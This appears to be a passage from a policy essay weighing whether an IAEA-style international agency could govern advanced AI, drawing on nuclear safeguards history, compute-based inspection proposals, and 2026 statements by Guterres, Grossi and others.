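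Since 1992 the main nuclear suppliers have agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states with comprehensive safeguards, which gave buyers a reason to accept inspectors. In 2008, under pressure from the United States, they exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. This suggests that AI suppliers would also find it hard to exclude a large market if a powerful country among them wanted to sell to it.

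A scientific panel like the one on climate change is designed to advise. The UN already has one for AI, so an agency would add little by repeating its work.

A joint laboratory modelled on CERN would do its own research. Members would share its costs and results, and it could set strict safety rules for its own staff. It would have no authority over competitors unless its members also agreed to close or absorb rival projects, as in the last stages of the partnership that Belfield proposes between the United States, its allies and companies. He would have the partnership absorb the remaining projects first and then seek agreements with adversaries.

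| Design | What it could do itself | What it would need from governments | Advisory by design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Enter agreed sites, measure, report breaches | A treaty granting access, and penalties from others | No |
| Certifying body | Grant, refuse or withdraw a certificate | National laws that exclude uncertified countries from trade | No, though a certificate has little force without those laws |
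| Scientific panel | Publish assessments | Money and members | Yes |
| Joint laboratory | Run its own research under its own rules | Funding, computers and staff | It makes no rules for outsiders |

The inspectorate and the certifying body could work together, since a certificate is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. The certifying body has the clear advantage of not having to wait for the Security Council, where the two leading AI powers each have a veto.

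### Disputed risks and private developers

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the usual criticisms of the comparison: AI has uses across the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, experts disagree about the risks, and nobody knows how fast it will develop. Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it provides a vocabulary, shows which past mistakes to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This is a persuasive defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not establish that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would work.

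Disagreement about risk is a serious obstacle. Governments knew by 1957 what an atomic bomb did to a city, but they still disagree about whether the most advanced AI could cause a comparable disaster. Al Ramiah and colleagues offer a partial answer. Because a compute threshold is only a proxy for danger, governments could agree to examine the largest training runs without first agreeing on what might go wrong. They would still have to agree that something might go wrong, or they would have no reason to accept the burden.

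Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection than critics suggest. Companies own many nuclear plants, and the IAEA inspects them under agreements with their governments, which require the owners to cooperate. An AI agency could inspect AI companies in the same way. Belfield estimates that it could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, as long as leading models still need huge amounts of compute. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if that changed, for example if companies learned to train a model across many small sites.

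The difficulty with companies is more likely to be secrecy. An AI developer's methods and weights are most of what it has to sell, whereas a uranium plant produces a standard product. Hatz describes research on nuclear safety cooperation that found a similar problem between states. Sharing more complex safety technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Tests that reveal only whether a chip is busy would help, which is one reason to develop them before they are needed for a treaty.

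### When the strongest states refuse

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The researchers think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI competition stable.

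Proposals to withhold chips risk a repeat of the Baruch Plan. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, criticises export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset" that leaves less room for cooperation, and calls for a global system centred on the UN. A Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher led the report, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. So some Chinese experts and companies will publicly support international AI governance, but probably not a version built on the American export controls, such as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement.

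The nuclear system avoids great-power refusal by exempting the great powers from mandatory inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspection under voluntary offers, which cover selected facilities and allow these states to withdraw material. India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspection only for particular items.

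The same exemption would weaken an AI agency far more. Gomes cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. An agency that inspected only other countries would cover roughly a tenth of that performance and few of the most advanced models. The IAEA could start with small reactors and work up, but an AI agency would need at least one of the two leading powers to accept inspectors almost from the beginning.

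Defenders of the idea can point out that refusal need not be permanent, since the Soviet Union went from opposing safeguards to helping write the NPT in about five years. Hatz also reports the argument that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals acceptable, as the atomic bomb did between 1944 and 1951. But most of the proposals from those years failed, and an agency that depends on such a moment needs a tested inspection method ready when it arrives.

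### Support and doubt in 2026

AI safety was prominent in the contest to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General. On 16 September Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga and one of eight candidates, called for the world to regulate AI the way it regulates nuclear weapons. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of an AFP story, reports that she considered an agreement between the United States and China essential and thought their presidents were becoming friends. She also said that raising awareness would not be difficult because everyone now knows AI is a problem. The story mentions no inspectorate or treaty text, so her call is stronger evidence of the comparison's popularity than of any plan to act on it.

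In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop an AI framework within a year and suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the world needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and named nuclear energy among the technologies that had earned trust because governments held their makers to account.

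Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is less keen on the comparison than many people outside the agency. Grossi, who was also running for UN Secretary-General (Idiart, 2026, *Rafael Grossi*), told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti in July that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He considered it almost impossible to cover developments in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to govern them all. He preferred to seek certain minimum guarantees through some common criteria and direct work with the leading companies, much as the IAEA works with Russia's nuclear company Rosatom. His view deserves weight because he knows what inspection requires. But Rosatom cooperates within a system of treaties and safeguards agreements, whereas an AI company would be free to end the arrangement at any time.

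Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October that an AI counterpart of the IAEA was unlikely. He called verifying a comprehensive ban "practically impossible", because advanced projects may be secret and the technology has many users, spreads quickly and can be built into many systems. He is right about a comprehensive ban, which would have to cover every copied model and every ordinary computer that can run one. His objection is weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, which for now need tens of thousands of chips and a power supply visible from orbit. Inspectors could find most of those sites without much help, but they would need permission from the US and Chinese governments to learn what the chips were doing, and neither government has offered it.
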